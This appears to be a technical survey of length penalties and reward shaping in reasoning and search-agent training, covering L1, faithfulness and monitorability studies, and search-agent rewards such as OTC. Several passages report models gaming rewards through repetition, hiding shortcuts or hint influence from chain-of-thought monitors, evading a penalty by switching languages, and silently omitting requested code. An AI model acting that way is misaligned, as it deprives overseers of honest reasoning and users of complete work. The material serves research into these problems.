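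After enough training, the model began to exploit the reward on hard questions by repeating itself. In the table, lengthening a wrong answer from 4,000 tokens to 12,000 reduces the loss from 0.93 to 0.57, whatever the extra text contains. The model also used the word "alternatively" less often, a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. It was probably deliberating less deeply as its responses grew longer. Laser-D's bonus for long wrong answers creates a similar incentive.

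Yeo and colleagues added a penalty for repeated n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. The penalty worked best when they applied it only to the repeated tokens instead of to the whole answer, which also contains useful reasoning.

*Gazal-R1* (2025) describes a medical model trained with a cosine reward of this kind. Its responses gradually grew longer, which the paper presents as a sign of more thorough reasoning. Length alone is weak evidence of that, because the reward gives longer wrong answers a higher score even if the extra text is only repetition.

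### Lengths stated in the prompt

A developer can also train one model to write at many lengths and let the user choose. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, did this with DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small mathematics model. They added an instruction to each training question to think for n tokens, with n drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward for their first model, L1-Exact, was

correct − 0.0003 × |n − ℓ|

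They then trained it for another 120 steps to treat n as a maximum. The reward for this second model, L1-Max, was

correct × clip(α × (n − ℓ) + 0.5, 0, 1)

where "clip" limits the value to between 0 and 1. The table shows both rewards for a request of 2,000 tokens, taking α as 0.0003 for L1-Max too.

| Actual length | L1-Exact, right | L1-Exact, wrong | L1-Max, right | L1-Max, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
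| 500 | 0.55 | −0.45 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 0.40 | −0.60 | 0 | 0 |

L1-Exact also applies its length reward to wrong answers. Doing so under the Kimi formula caused models to stop reasoning, but it is less dangerous here because a short wrong answer gains only if the prompt asked for a short answer. Even a group of entirely wrong answers can teach the model to follow the requested length.

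On mathematics tests, L1-Exact's average length was within about 3% of the requested length. This figure overstates its precision because answers that are too long cancel out answers that are too short. If half the answers to a 1,000-token request have 800 tokens and half have 1,200, the average error is zero. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this cancellation, was 18%, and longer training reduced it to 10%. On tests outside mathematics, average length missed the request by 20% to 40%. The largest errors came from requests for many tokens on MMLU, a general-knowledge test where long reasoning is mostly unnecessary.

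L1-Exact was about 1% less accurate than the same starting model trained with a 4,000-token limit and no length control. Most of the loss was on AIME, where the model without length control could write more on difficult problems. L1-Max matched that model's accuracy, often with half as many tokens as L1-Exact. These comparisons don't measure how much accuracy was lost to the 4,000-token limit itself. Aggarwal and Welleck expect that training with longer limits would let L1 match the original model, which was trained with up to 24,000 tokens.

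At low budgets of 512 or 1,024 tokens, L1's accuracy was 20 to 25 percentage points higher than that of budget forcing, a method that cuts a model off when it reaches the limit or adds the word "Wait" if it stops too early. L1 had learned to finish its reasoning within the budget, whereas budget forcing often cut the reasoning off partway.

L1 also used words associated with self-correction and verification about twice as often per token in 4,096-token responses as in 512-token ones. Since the longer responses have eight times as many tokens, they contain about 16 times as many of these words. A user who requests a short answer is therefore likely to get much less checking.

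### Padding and one-sided budgets

If L1-Exact can solve a problem in 500 tokens but the prompt asks for 2,000, stopping early costs it 0.45. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that predicts what an online shopper will search for next, objects to exact targets because a model can fill the budget with repetition. Its developers instead penalize only the excess over a budget that they calculate separately for each input. They sample several answers, keep those of acceptable quality, and set the budget near the shortest of them. The reward is then

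quality × exp(−λ × excess)

where the excess is a fraction of the budget. If three acceptable answers have 20, 30 and 60 tokens of reasoning and the budget is 20, the longest has an excess of 2. With λ = 0.1, it loses 18% of its reward. An answer with 10 tokens earns no more than an equally good one with 20.

Compared with training on quality alone, the median reasoning length fell from 62 tokens to 14, and the quality measure rose from 73.2% to 78.6%. But as the model's acceptable answers become shorter, so does the budget for the next round, down to a minimum set by the developers. The method therefore relies on the quality check to reject answers that have dropped necessary reasoning.

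### INTELLECT-2 and larger models

In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) applied the L1-Exact reward to QwQ-32B, a model about twenty times as large as the original L1 model. They trained it on computers contributed by volunteers around the world. They kept the coefficient of 0.0003 but used a few fixed target lengths to make the task easier to learn. In the main run, the targets were 2,000, 4,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000 tokens.

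If the target is 10,000 tokens, a correct answer of 9,000 tokens scores 1 − 0.0003 × 1,000 = 0.7. A correct answer of 6,000 tokens scores −0.2, while a wrong answer of exactly 10,000 tokens scores 0. Any correct answer that misses its target by more than 3,333 tokens scores below a wrong answer that hits it. Such misses were rare in L1, which trained with responses of at most 4,000 tokens, but responses in INTELLECT-2 could be as long as 32,000 tokens.

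The model did not learn to follow its budget strictly. The length penalty declined during training, but much more slowly than in trial runs with models of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Jaghouar and colleagues say the runs were too short, and wonder whether a larger coefficient on the penalty would have helped. The coefficient already looks large for these targets, since missing the target by 3,000 more tokens lowers the reward by 0.9, nearly as much as getting the answer wrong. A larger coefficient would also have made wrong answers outscore right ones more often.

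Because length control was so weak, they tested the model only with the 10,000-token instruction. It scored 78.8% on AIME 2024 and 64.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 76.6% and 64.8% for QwQ-32B. The length term therefore did not prevent a slight improvement, but these scores don't show how accurate the model is at smaller budgets.

### Low, medium and high effort

Many users now choose an effort level instead of a number of tokens. Raschka (2026) notes in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, comes in three sizes with about five or six effort settings each. A label such as "low" can work like L1's token count if training links it to a shorter length. Some developers have published how they trained such settings.

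*HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a model from the South Korean company Naver with both L1 rewards. Its developers wrote a length limit of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 tokens into the prompt. They trained the model for about 300 steps with the exact-length reward to teach it to control its length, then for about 100 steps with the maximum-length reward to save tokens where possible. Ring-Zero's developers linked each of their three tiers to an instruction and a hard token limit.

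A developer could also give each label its own length penalty. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.1 per 1,000 tokens favoured a policy that wrote 1,000 tokens over a more accurate one that wrote 3,000. With a penalty of 0.01, the short policy would receive a reward of 0.79 and the long one 0.97. If the penalty were 0.1 for "low" and 0.01 for "high", training would favour short answers after "low" and long answers after "high", without a target length for either.

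Raschka, writing from outside OpenAI, explains how a developer can build a model with several effort modes. This shows what would work, but it is weaker evidence of how OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 than the company's own account would be. Longer answers at higher settings could result from an exact length target, a token limit or a penalty that varies by label.

Response lengths could help narrow down which method was used. An exact target should produce similar lengths on easy and hard questions, as L1-Exact was trained to do. A hard limit should leave almost no answers above a certain length, while a separate length penalty for each effort label should let length vary with difficulty, without a sharp cutoff. But an effort setting may change more than the length of one chain of thought. Raschka describes GPT-5.6's Ultra setting as using about the same effort level as Max, but with four subagents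 to speed up the work.

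## Effects of length penalties on faithfulness and thoroughness

A length penalty makes a model write less, but it doesn't determine what the model leaves out. Sometimes the model omits only unnecessary text. Arora and Zanette asked a 7-billion-parameter model for the sum of 1 and 1. Before training, it wrote more than a page, with digressions on number lines, Python and the Peano axioms. After training with a length penalty of α = 0.4, it used three sentences of reasoning.

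Developers and automated monitors read chains of thought to find out whether a model copied a hint, went along with a user's opinion or took a shortcut. Acknowledging such an influence rarely makes the answer more accurate, so a model trained with a length penalty might learn to omit it. The chain of thought would then be less faithful, because it would leave out something the answer depended on, and less monitorable, because a reader could no longer detect the influence.

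But an acknowledgement is short. Under a penalty of 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, a 20-token sentence lowers the reward by 0.002, and a long chain of thought usually contains hundreds of tokens of restatement that the model could drop first. Whether acknowledgements disappear therefore has to be tested experimentally, and results so far conflict.

### The hinted-question test

Many of these experiments use multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Researchers ask each question once as written and once with a hint that points to a particular option. In the best-known version, the hint is that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C when it sees the hint, the hint probably influenced it. The faithfulness score is the share of these switched answers in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

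Arora and Zanette ran this test on their length-penalized models and reported that faithfulness fell. They counted a chain of thought as faithful if it contained certain keywords, such as "Stanford" or "professor".

Two researchers repeated the test in a two-week project in early 2026 and found the opposite. They used Arora and Zanette's reward to train Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 2,400 mathematics problems, and also included the 7-billion-parameter model that Arora and Zanette had trained. They tested the models on about 5,000 MMLU questions with several kinds of hint. On all three models, faithfulness rose with the strength of the penalty, roughly in proportion to how much the penalty had shortened the model's answers to MATH-500 problems.

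### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

The two groups counted different things as faithful. In the replication, a language model judged whether the chain of thought gave the hint as a reason for the answer. If the model being tested wrote that the professor favours C but that it should work the problem out for itself, and then chose C, a keyword search would count the answer as faithful and the judge would not.

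The invented figures below show how the two scores can move in opposite directions for the same model.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that switched to the hinted option | 200 | 200 |
| Chain of thought mentions the hint | 120 (60%) | 100 (50%) |
| Chain of thought gives the hint as a reason | 40 (20%) | 60 (30%) |

Something like this seems to have happened with Arora and Zanette's models. When the two researchers counted mentions, their results were close to the original ones for all but one of the saved models. When they counted only answers that relied on the hint, faithfulness increased with the penalty for every kind of hint.

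The stricter count is closer to what faithfulness means, because a model that mentions the professor and then claims to ignore the advice is misdescribing how it reached its answer. But even a bare mention tells a human reader or a monitor that the hint was there and might have mattered. They lose that information when mentions fall, even if the remaining mentions describe the hint's influence more accurately.

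Faithfulness also changed a lot depending on whether the hint came at the start, middle or end of the prompt. The two researchers had to try several positions before they reproduced the original figures. Their results mostly come from hints in the middle, where models switched answers most often.

Both versions of the test also score only answers that switched, so a model is scored on different sets of questions before and after training. Some switches also happen by chance, because a model whose answers to a question vary without a hint will sometimes land on the hinted option anyway. In those cases the hint had no influence for the chain of thought to acknowledge, but the test still counts it as unfaithful.

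### Answers of equal length

Earlier work at Anthropic found that shorter chains of thought tend to be more faithful on this test, so a length penalty might raise the score just by making the model write more of the short answers it could already produce.

To check this, the two researchers sorted Qwen3-4B's switched answers by length. Among answers of similar length, those from models trained with a stronger penalty were still more faithful. The researchers then calculated how faithful the original model would be if its answers had the same lengths as the trained model's. For the model trained with the strongest penalty, the change in lengths left about 59% of the increase in faithfulness unexplained.

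This comparison is good evidence against the simplest explanation, but it doesn't hold everything else equal. An answer of 500 tokens may be short for the original model and long for the penalized one, so the two models may have written answers of that length to questions of different difficulty.

The two researchers also asked the models afterwards whether the hint had been a significant input. They asked twice, once with "yes" as the admission and once with "no", because models tend to favour one of the two words. When the original reasoning had mentioned the hint, penalized models acknowledged its influence more often, even when they were given the unpenalized model's reasoning to read. This is weaker evidence, since a model can infer from a text that a hint mattered without access to what caused the answer.

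Nobody has a good explanation for the increase in faithfulness. The penalty applied only to correct answers to mathematics problems without hints, so training never directly rewarded or punished acknowledging a hint. One idea involved backtracking, which fell from an average of 19.14 times per MATH-500 answer to 6.39 in Arora and Zanette's experiments. Shorter answers have less room for backtracking, but in the replication the word "wait" also became rarer per token during training. However, among answers of the same length to hinted questions, those with more backtracking were more faithful, so a drop in backtracking would predict a fall in faithfulness. The two researchers suspect that some models go back and forth between the right option and the hinted one until they mention the hint to decide between them, but they did not test this.

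A report by NeuronFeed describes experiments that suggest the opposite. Under length penalties, a monitor's detection rate for misleading hints fell from 69% to 49% for Qwen3-14B and from 60% to 48% for a 4-billion-parameter model. To control for length, the researchers deleted random sentences from full chains of thought until they were as short as the compressed ones. The compressed chains still mentioned hints much less often than the randomly shortened ones. If that is right, training removed mentions of hints disproportionately. This account is second-hand, so it deserves less weight than the other results, but it covers a larger model than any of them.

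### Skipped words, missing code and shorter refusals

The replication also looked for signs that a length penalty makes models less thorough. In one task, the researchers gave Qwen3-4B a text of about 2,500 tokens in which "independent" was misspelled once, and asked how many spelling errors it contained. Before training, the model went through the text word by word and was right in 94 of 100 attempts. After 100 steps with α = 0.4, it was right in 84. In half of those failures, it had checked the text a paragraph at a time and found no errors.

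The model chose the quicker method at the start of its reasoning, so the penalty had changed its plan for the task as well as its wording. When instructed to work step by step, it used the old method again. Training had made the model less likely to use that method but had not removed its ability to do so.

The 10-point drop is about 2.3 standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance, though it could be. All 200 attempts used the same text with the same mistake. The baseline was the model before any reinforcement learning, so some of the change could have come from training on mathematics in general.

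The second task was to turn one method of a Python class into a separate function and return the complete, working code. The two researchers sampled 50 answers per problem from their most heavily penalized model, and its success rate fell sharply on two problems. It usually wrote the new function correctly and copied the class up to where the old method had been, but then it often stopped, leaving out every later method.

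None of the missing methods needed changes. When the researchers reordered the class so that a later method needed an edit, performance recovered completely. They conclude that the model still did the essential part of the job and left out only code it would have copied unchanged. That reading is generous, because the request was for the full code, and a user who replaced the old file with the answer would lose working methods.

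A language model that read the chains of thought could not predict which answers would leave code out, because the model that wrote them never stated a decision to do so. Higher scores on the hinted-question test therefore don't mean that the reasoning reveals every shortcut. Comparing the returned code with the original would have easily caught the omissions.

The length penalty changed the style of refusals more than their number. The two researchers gave three models 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception. Compared with the same training without a penalty, terse refusals rose by roughly 5 percentage points for Qwen3-4B, 8 for the DeepSeek-distilled model and 3 for Nemotron, while refusals with an explanation became less common. Compliance rates changed only slightly, and not in the same direction for every model. A terse refusal is as safe as a long one, but it tells a user with a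 legitimate purpose less about what the problem was.

On 100 ordinary chat requests, a language-model judge found no clear difference in invented facts, confused reasoning, tone or amount of information. A sample of that size would reveal only a large change.

These results come from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The strongest penalty cut Qwen3-4B's output to about 15% of its original length, and the researchers could not shorten it further without damaging the model's abilities. They expect that behaviour would change at some point with further shortening, since an empty chain of thought cannot faithfully reflect a model's reasoning.

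### Three length rewards on three models

The replication tested one formula, while *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared three: ThinkPrune's hard token limit, L1's target length in the prompt, and the Kimi k1.5 penalty, which depends on an answer's length relative to other answers to the same question. The researchers used each to train Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on 2,223 competition math problems, producing nine trained models. They tested the L1 models with requests for 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which gives 15 combinations of model and setting in total.

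They measured faithfulness by how well the reasoning helps someone predict the model's other answers. Suppose a model judges whether a patient has diabetes. A second model, the predictor, sees that patient's details and the first model's answer, then guesses what the first model would answer about a similar patient. It makes one guess without the chain of thought and one with it. If a_no and a_cot are the shares of correct guesses, the score is

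(a_cot − a_no) / (1 − a_no)

For Olmo3-7B before training, the predictors were right 64.2% of the time without the reasoning and 77.9% with it. The reasoning therefore removed 13.7 of the 35.8 percentage points of error, for a score of 38.4%. The table gives this score for all the settings, averaged over seven tasks. Six involve predicting something about a person, such as income or heart disease, and one is about whom a self-driving car should spare.

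| Model | Before training | ThinkPrune | Kimi penalty | L1, 512 tokens | L1, 1,000 tokens | L1, 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32.7% | 29.0% | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.3% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.8% | 29.6% | 33.1% | 30.6% | 26.4% | 25.3% |
| Olmo3-7B | 38.4% | 38.5% | 29.7% | 21.5% | 21.3% | 20.3% |

The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, but it did not closely follow reasoning length. The Kimi penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65%, and the score rose. ThinkPrune shortened the reasoning of Qwen3-8B by 42% and of Olmo3-7B by 29%, with almost no change in the score. Both models scored lowest under L1 with its longest target.

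Lewis-Lim and colleagues attribute most of the losses to inconsistency. If a model gives answer A to a question 60% of the time, no explanation can let someone predict its answer with more than 60% accuracy. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and calculated the best score any explanation could have achieved. For Qwen3-4B, this maximum fell 14.8 points under the Kimi penalty, from 64.0% to 49.2%. Before training, the reasoning scored about half the maximum. If that share had stayed the same, the score would have fallen by a little over 7 points, or about 80% of the actual loss.

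The clearest case is diabetes prediction, where Olmo3-7B's faithfulness score fell from 76.7% to 11.8% after L1 training with a 1,000-token target. Before this training, the model answered yes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and its reasoning gave glucose as the deciding factor. Afterward, it answered yes in 91% of attempts for patients in the diabetic range, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented glucose as the main factor, but its answers no longer reliably followed glucose levels.

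Whether this counts as a loss of faithfulness depends on the definition. The reasoning may describe each answer as well as it did before, but a doctor who used it to predict the next answer would often be wrong. Some tasks showed the opposite effect. When predicting which customers would respond to a bank's marketing, Qwen3-4B became more consistent after L1 training, and its score rose by about 20 points.

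Inconsistency doesn't explain all of the loss. In three of the 11 settings with a significant loss, all on Qwen3-4B, the lower ceiling accounts for less than half of it, and for L1 with the two shorter targets, only about a quarter. The reasoning also became less useful when the similar case had a different answer, which is when an observer most needs to know what the answer depends on. Even before training, it made the predictors slightly worse on such cases. In one example, Olmo3-7B answered no for a patient with low genetic risk and yes for an otherwise identical patient with medium risk. Its reasoning about the first patient had played down genetics and treated glucose as decisive, so all three predictors guessed no for the second. After training, the reasoning reduced predictor accuracy on cases with changed answers by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

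The comparison's main weakness is that it lacks control models trained in the same way but without a length reward. L1's low scores at 3,000 tokens suggest that something other than brevity affects them, possibly the training on competition mathematics itself. The two researchers who repeated Arora and Zanette's test did include such a control.

### Detecting outside influences

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested monitorability, using a method similar to the hinted-question test. They added a cue to a question and checked whether it changed the model's answer. Another language model then judged, from the chain of thought alone, whether the cue had influenced the answer.

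Unlike the simpler test, the score allows for cued answers that the model would have given anyway, and it penalizes false alarms. Suppose the model gives a certain answer 20% of the time without the cue and 50% with it. The cue then accounts for at least 30 of every 50 such answers, or 60%. If the monitor flags 45% of them, its detection score is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. The method multiplies this by the geometric mean of the shares of uninfluenced answers that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged with and without the cue. If these shares are 0.8 and 0.9, the final score is about 0.64. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

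One set of cues revealed what the user would like to hear, either in a short profile or in material such as emails and browsing history. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, although some chains of thought were 70% shorter. Even the shortest tended to begin by summarizing the user's views and relating the answer to them. The models also did not become more inclined to please the user.

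The other cues were sentences added to 150 medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a certain wrong option. Most trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less. With a 512-token target, the scores of all three L1 models fell by more than 0.2, with Qwen3-4B dropping from 0.87 to 0.62. The size of the drop tracked how much training had shortened a model's reasoning, not the final length of that reasoning. For example, Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer chains of thought than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 compared with Qwen3-8B's 0.83.

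With that target, the monitor judged that Qwen3-8B's reasoning ignored the cue in 40% of the responses that gave the cued answer, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B's reasoning more often mentioned the cue but treated it as agreeing with a medical argument, in 37% of such responses, up from 11%. A keyword search would have counted those responses as faithful and missed the decline. Counting mentions would therefore have made the penalty's effect look better than the stricter measure did, whereas with Arora and Zanette's models it made the effect look worse.

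The training also made some models easier to mislead. After training with the Kimi penalty, a sentence about what doctors most often diagnose raised Olmo3-7B's rate of giving the wrong option by 39 percentage points, compared with 25 before training. The monitorability score doesn't reflect this because it measures only whether the reasoning reveals an influence. It also covers only questions on which the cue had an effect, so different models are again scored on different questions.

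These results are fairly reassuring for detecting a user's influence on an answer, but less so for medical cues under heavy compression. They don't extend to agents that carry out long tasks. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tried to include agents with hidden objectives, but even models with 32 billion parameters could not complete the tasks reliably enough to be tested.

### Penalizing length and penalizing content

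Earlier studies of a single length penalty also disagreed. As Lewis-Lim et al. summarize them, MacDermott et al. (2025) found that a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, though models learned to get around the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. Kaufmann et al. (2026) predicted that length penalties would make models harder to monitor, and confirmed this in toy tasks that penalized reasoning above a fixed length.

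The evidence on penalizing the content of reasoning is more consistent. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that when they penalized signs of reward hacking in the chain of thought, models continued to hack, but their chains of thought no longer showed the intent to do so.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a similar result from a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The run did not contribute to any released model. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.

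A penalty for mentioning shortcuts discourages disclosure more directly than a length penalty does. Suppose two answers take the same shortcut and only one mentions it. If the mention reduces the reward by 0.5, the answer without it gets 1 and the other gets 0.5, so training favours leaving it out. Under a length penalty, the model could gain as much reward by cutting any other sentence of the same length. Answers to the same question also usually differ by hundreds of tokens for other reasons, and those differences affect their rewards far more than the mention does.

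The length experiments on Qwen, Nemotron and Olmo models were also a mild test, because their training problems offered no shortcuts for the models to acknowledge. Penalizing length on tasks that do offer shortcuts would be riskier, since a model could take a shortcut without explaining it and still earn the full outcome reward while using fewer tokens.

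## Search agents that stop answering or search too much

A search agent is a language model that can look things up before it answers. It writes a query between two tags, and a program runs the query and inserts the results into the text. The model reads them, then either searches again or writes its answer between another pair of tags. Some prompts also require it to write its reasoning before each step. Shaping terms can therefore affect how often an agent searches, whether it answers, and how much it writes.

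In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied Search-R1, a 2025 method for training search agents by reinforcement learning. They varied the prompt, reward and training algorithm one at a time. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters for 600 steps on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Each search returned three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They tested the models on seven sets of questions, three about single facts and four that require combining several facts.

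### Think tags that piled up before a collapse

Search-R1's prompt includes an instruction to reason inside think tags every time the model gets new information. Xu and colleagues compared it with a shorter prompt that has no instruction about reasoning. They used PPO with both prompts, and the reward was exact match, which is 1 if the answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Unlike Ring-Zero's reward, it included no bonus for using the tags.

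With the original prompt, training eventually collapsed. Responses suddenly became much longer and filled with think tags. Shortly before the collapse, the model was asked when the Jacksonville Jaguars last made the playoffs. It wrote three think blocks containing only "Jacksonville Jaguars", "last playoff appearance" and "2007", then searched and gave the right answer, 2017. After the collapse, it was asked when the first Curious George book came out. It found a passage that gave the year as 1941, then repeated "1941" in one block after another.

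In the steps before the collapse, responses with more think tags tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.43, compared with about −0.05 in a stable run. The correlation covers the last 10 steps according to the main text, but the last 100 according to the appendix. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add more tags because training credited the tags for right answers. This can happen without a format reward, because training also reinforces the unnecessary parts of a correct response.

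Searching could be a simpler explanation for the correlation, however. The prompt asks for a new block of reasoning after each search, so a response that includes a search should have more tags than one without, and is also more likely to be right. Comparing responses with the same number of searches would show whether more tags still correlated with higher rewards.

The shorter prompt kept training stable and raised average accuracy from 0.403 to 0.422 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.289 to 0.297 for the smaller one. Nearly half of the larger model's gain came from HotpotQA, where accuracy rose from 0.361 to 0.427. Its accuracy fell slightly on two of the other three datasets whose questions require several facts. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the think tags made training unstable than that reasoning is useless to a search agent.

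### An agent that stopped answering

An exact-match reward gives no credit to the answer "Luther Halsey Gulick" if the reference answer is "Luther Gulick". Many developers use the F1 score instead, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Two of the three words in "Luther Halsey Gulick" are in the reference, so its precision is 2/3. It includes both words of the reference, so its recall is 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.8 here.

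When Xu and colleagues trained with F1 as the reward, using the shorter prompt, the model began to leave questions unanswered. Its overall score dropped sharply, but accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed about the same. For example, a model that answers half the questions and gets 40% of those right has an overall accuracy of 20%. The model lost right answers along with wrong ones, which doesn't look like caution. If it had skipped mainly the questions it would have got wrong, accuracy on the rest would have risen.

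Xu and colleagues explain that a missing answer and a wrong answer both earn zero, so the model can avoid the effort of reasoning without penalty. This explains why the reward did not discourage missing answers more than wrong ones, but not why missing answers became more common, since answering never earns less than not answering and sometimes earns more. Exact match also gives zero in both cases, yet training with exact match and the same prompt was stable. F1's partial credit should, if anything, make answering more attractive, so it remains unclear why the model drifted toward not answering.

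Their correction subtracts a small penalty for each missing action:

reward = F1 − 0.1 × (1 if the agent never searched) − 0.1 × (1 if it gave no answer)

The table applies it to four rollouts. The last two columns subtract the mean of the four rewards to show which rollouts training would favour.

| Rollout | F1 reward | Corrected reward | F1 minus mean | Corrected minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
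| Searches, answers correctly | 1 | 1 | +0.50 | +0.55 |
| Answers correctly without searching | 1 | 0.9 | +0.50 | +0.45 |
| Searches, answers wrongly | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.45 |
| Searches, gives no answer | 0 | −0.1 | −0.50 | −0.55 |

A rollout with neither a search nor an answer would receive a reward of −0.2. The penalties are small enough that a right answer always receives a much higher reward than a wrong one, but giving no answer now receives a lower reward than answering wrongly.

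With the correction, the model kept answering and training was stable. The table gives average scores over the seven tests.

| Training reward | 7B, exact match | 7B, F1 | 3B, exact match | 3B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| Corrected F1 | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

Training on plain F1 gave lower F1 scores than training on exact match, but adding two penalties to the F1 reward reversed this. Xu and colleagues did not add the same penalties to exact match, so the lead over exact match may come from the penalties rather than from partial credit. They also added both penalties together, so it is unclear how much the search penalty contributed.

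Their final recipe, Search-R1++, combines the shorter prompt and the corrected reward with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't need PPO's second network. It reached 0.442 with the larger model and 0.331 with the smaller one. REINFORCE with exact match had already reached 0.425 and 0.328, so the corrected reward added little for the smaller model. (The published average for the larger model with exact match is 0.437, but that figure weights the tests differently. The 0.425 here counts all seven equally.)

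### Guessing and admitting ignorance

An agent might learn to guess when it should admit that it doesn't know, with or without a penalty for not answering. Suppose the searches found nothing useful and a guess has a 5% chance of being right. Under the corrected reward, the guess earns 0.05 on average and not answering earns −0.1. Writing "I don't know" between the answer tags earns 0, because it counts as an answer but doesn't match the reference. Without the penalty, not answering would also earn 0, so guessing would still earn the most on average.

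Training on correctness alone seems to make models less likely to admit that they don't know an answer. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ReSearch, a version of it trained to search by rewarding correct answers. The prompt told both models to reply "I don't know" if they could not solve a question. On 80 questions, training raised accuracy from 41.3% to 51.3% but cut the share of "I don't know" replies from 18.8% to 3.7%. As a result, the share of questions answered wrongly rose from 40% to 45%.

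Rewarding a search agent for admitting ignorance can make it stop answering. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained the same Qwen model with GRPO and a fixed reward for declining to answer. Without prior fine-tuning on search examples, a model given a reward of 0.05 for declining did so on 99.9% of questions and got none right. They point out that declining is much easier than searching in several steps. GRPO's normalization probably made this worse. If three rollouts are wrong and one declines, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0.05, and the rollout that declined gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a right answer would get in its place.

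Liu and colleagues saw a milder version of this with a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know", even though they gave it only when no rollout in the group was right. The model gave up on hard questions, and its accuracy improved more slowly. They therefore switched the reward off for most of early training, until accuracy stopped rising. They also withheld it on questions where the rollouts gave many different answers, which they took to mean the model was still exploring.

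Zhang and colleagues made the reward for declining to answer depend on how hard the question is for the model. They estimated p, the model's chance of answering correctly, and set the base reward for declining to 1 − p^0.2. That is about 0.13 for a question the model solves half the time and 0.45 for one it solves 5% of the time. The program lowers this reward when the model declines more often than expected and raises it when the model declines too rarely.

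They applied this to a model that had first learned from examples of good searches. Compared with the same training without a reward for declining to answer, it reduced right answers from 55.2% to 52.9% of questions and wrong answers from 43.6% to 27.9%. The objection to Xu and colleagues' reward is therefore partly right. Their reward gives the agent no reason to admit ignorance, and the agent's accuracy scores don't show how often it makes up an answer. But removing the penalty for not answering would not fix this, because rewarding only correct answers also encourages guessing.

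### OTC: a lower reward for each extra search

The corrected reward also encourages the agent to search when it doesn't need to, because a correct answer given without searching loses 0.1. Other developers want agents to search less, because each search takes time and often costs money. Even when the reward has no term for searching, the training algorithm affects how often an agent searches. In Xu and colleagues' exact-match runs, the larger model averaged about two searches per question with PPO, whether the question needed one fact or several. With REINFORCE, it averaged 1.0 on single-fact questions and 1.7 on the others.

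Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, introduced OTC, a reward for answering correctly with as few tool calls as possible. It multiplies the reward for correctness by a factor that depends on the number of searches, so wrong answers earn zero however few searches they use, as in Arora and Zanette's length penalty. When Wang and colleagues added the two terms instead, the model raised its reward by searching less without answering correctly.

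PPO samples only one answer per question in each step, so OTC's PPO version can't compare several. With a limit of four searches, its factor is

cos(πm / (2m + 4))

The GRPO version compares m with n, the fewest searches in any right answer to that question so far. If n is at least 1, the factor is

sin(πm / (m + n))

If n is 0, it uses the PPO formula. The table shows the reward for a right answer when n = 1. The last column is for LightSearcher, a later method whose baseline is also the fewest searches.

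| Searches | OTC with PPO | OTC with GRPO | LightSearcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

OTC no longer protects against rewarding wrong answers if the correctness score includes a format reward, because a wrong answer in the right format then earns more with fewer searches. Wang and colleagues consider this acceptable because fewer searches cost less, but the same incentive caused trouble when they added the reward terms together.

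The next table compares OTC with Search-R1, giving exact-match scores with the average number of searches in brackets.

| Model and algorithm | Natural Questions, Search-R1 | Natural Questions, OTC | HotpotQA, Search-R1 | HotpotQA, OTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 0.403 (1.74) | 0.355 (1.01) | 0.279 (1.72) | 0.260 (1.03) |
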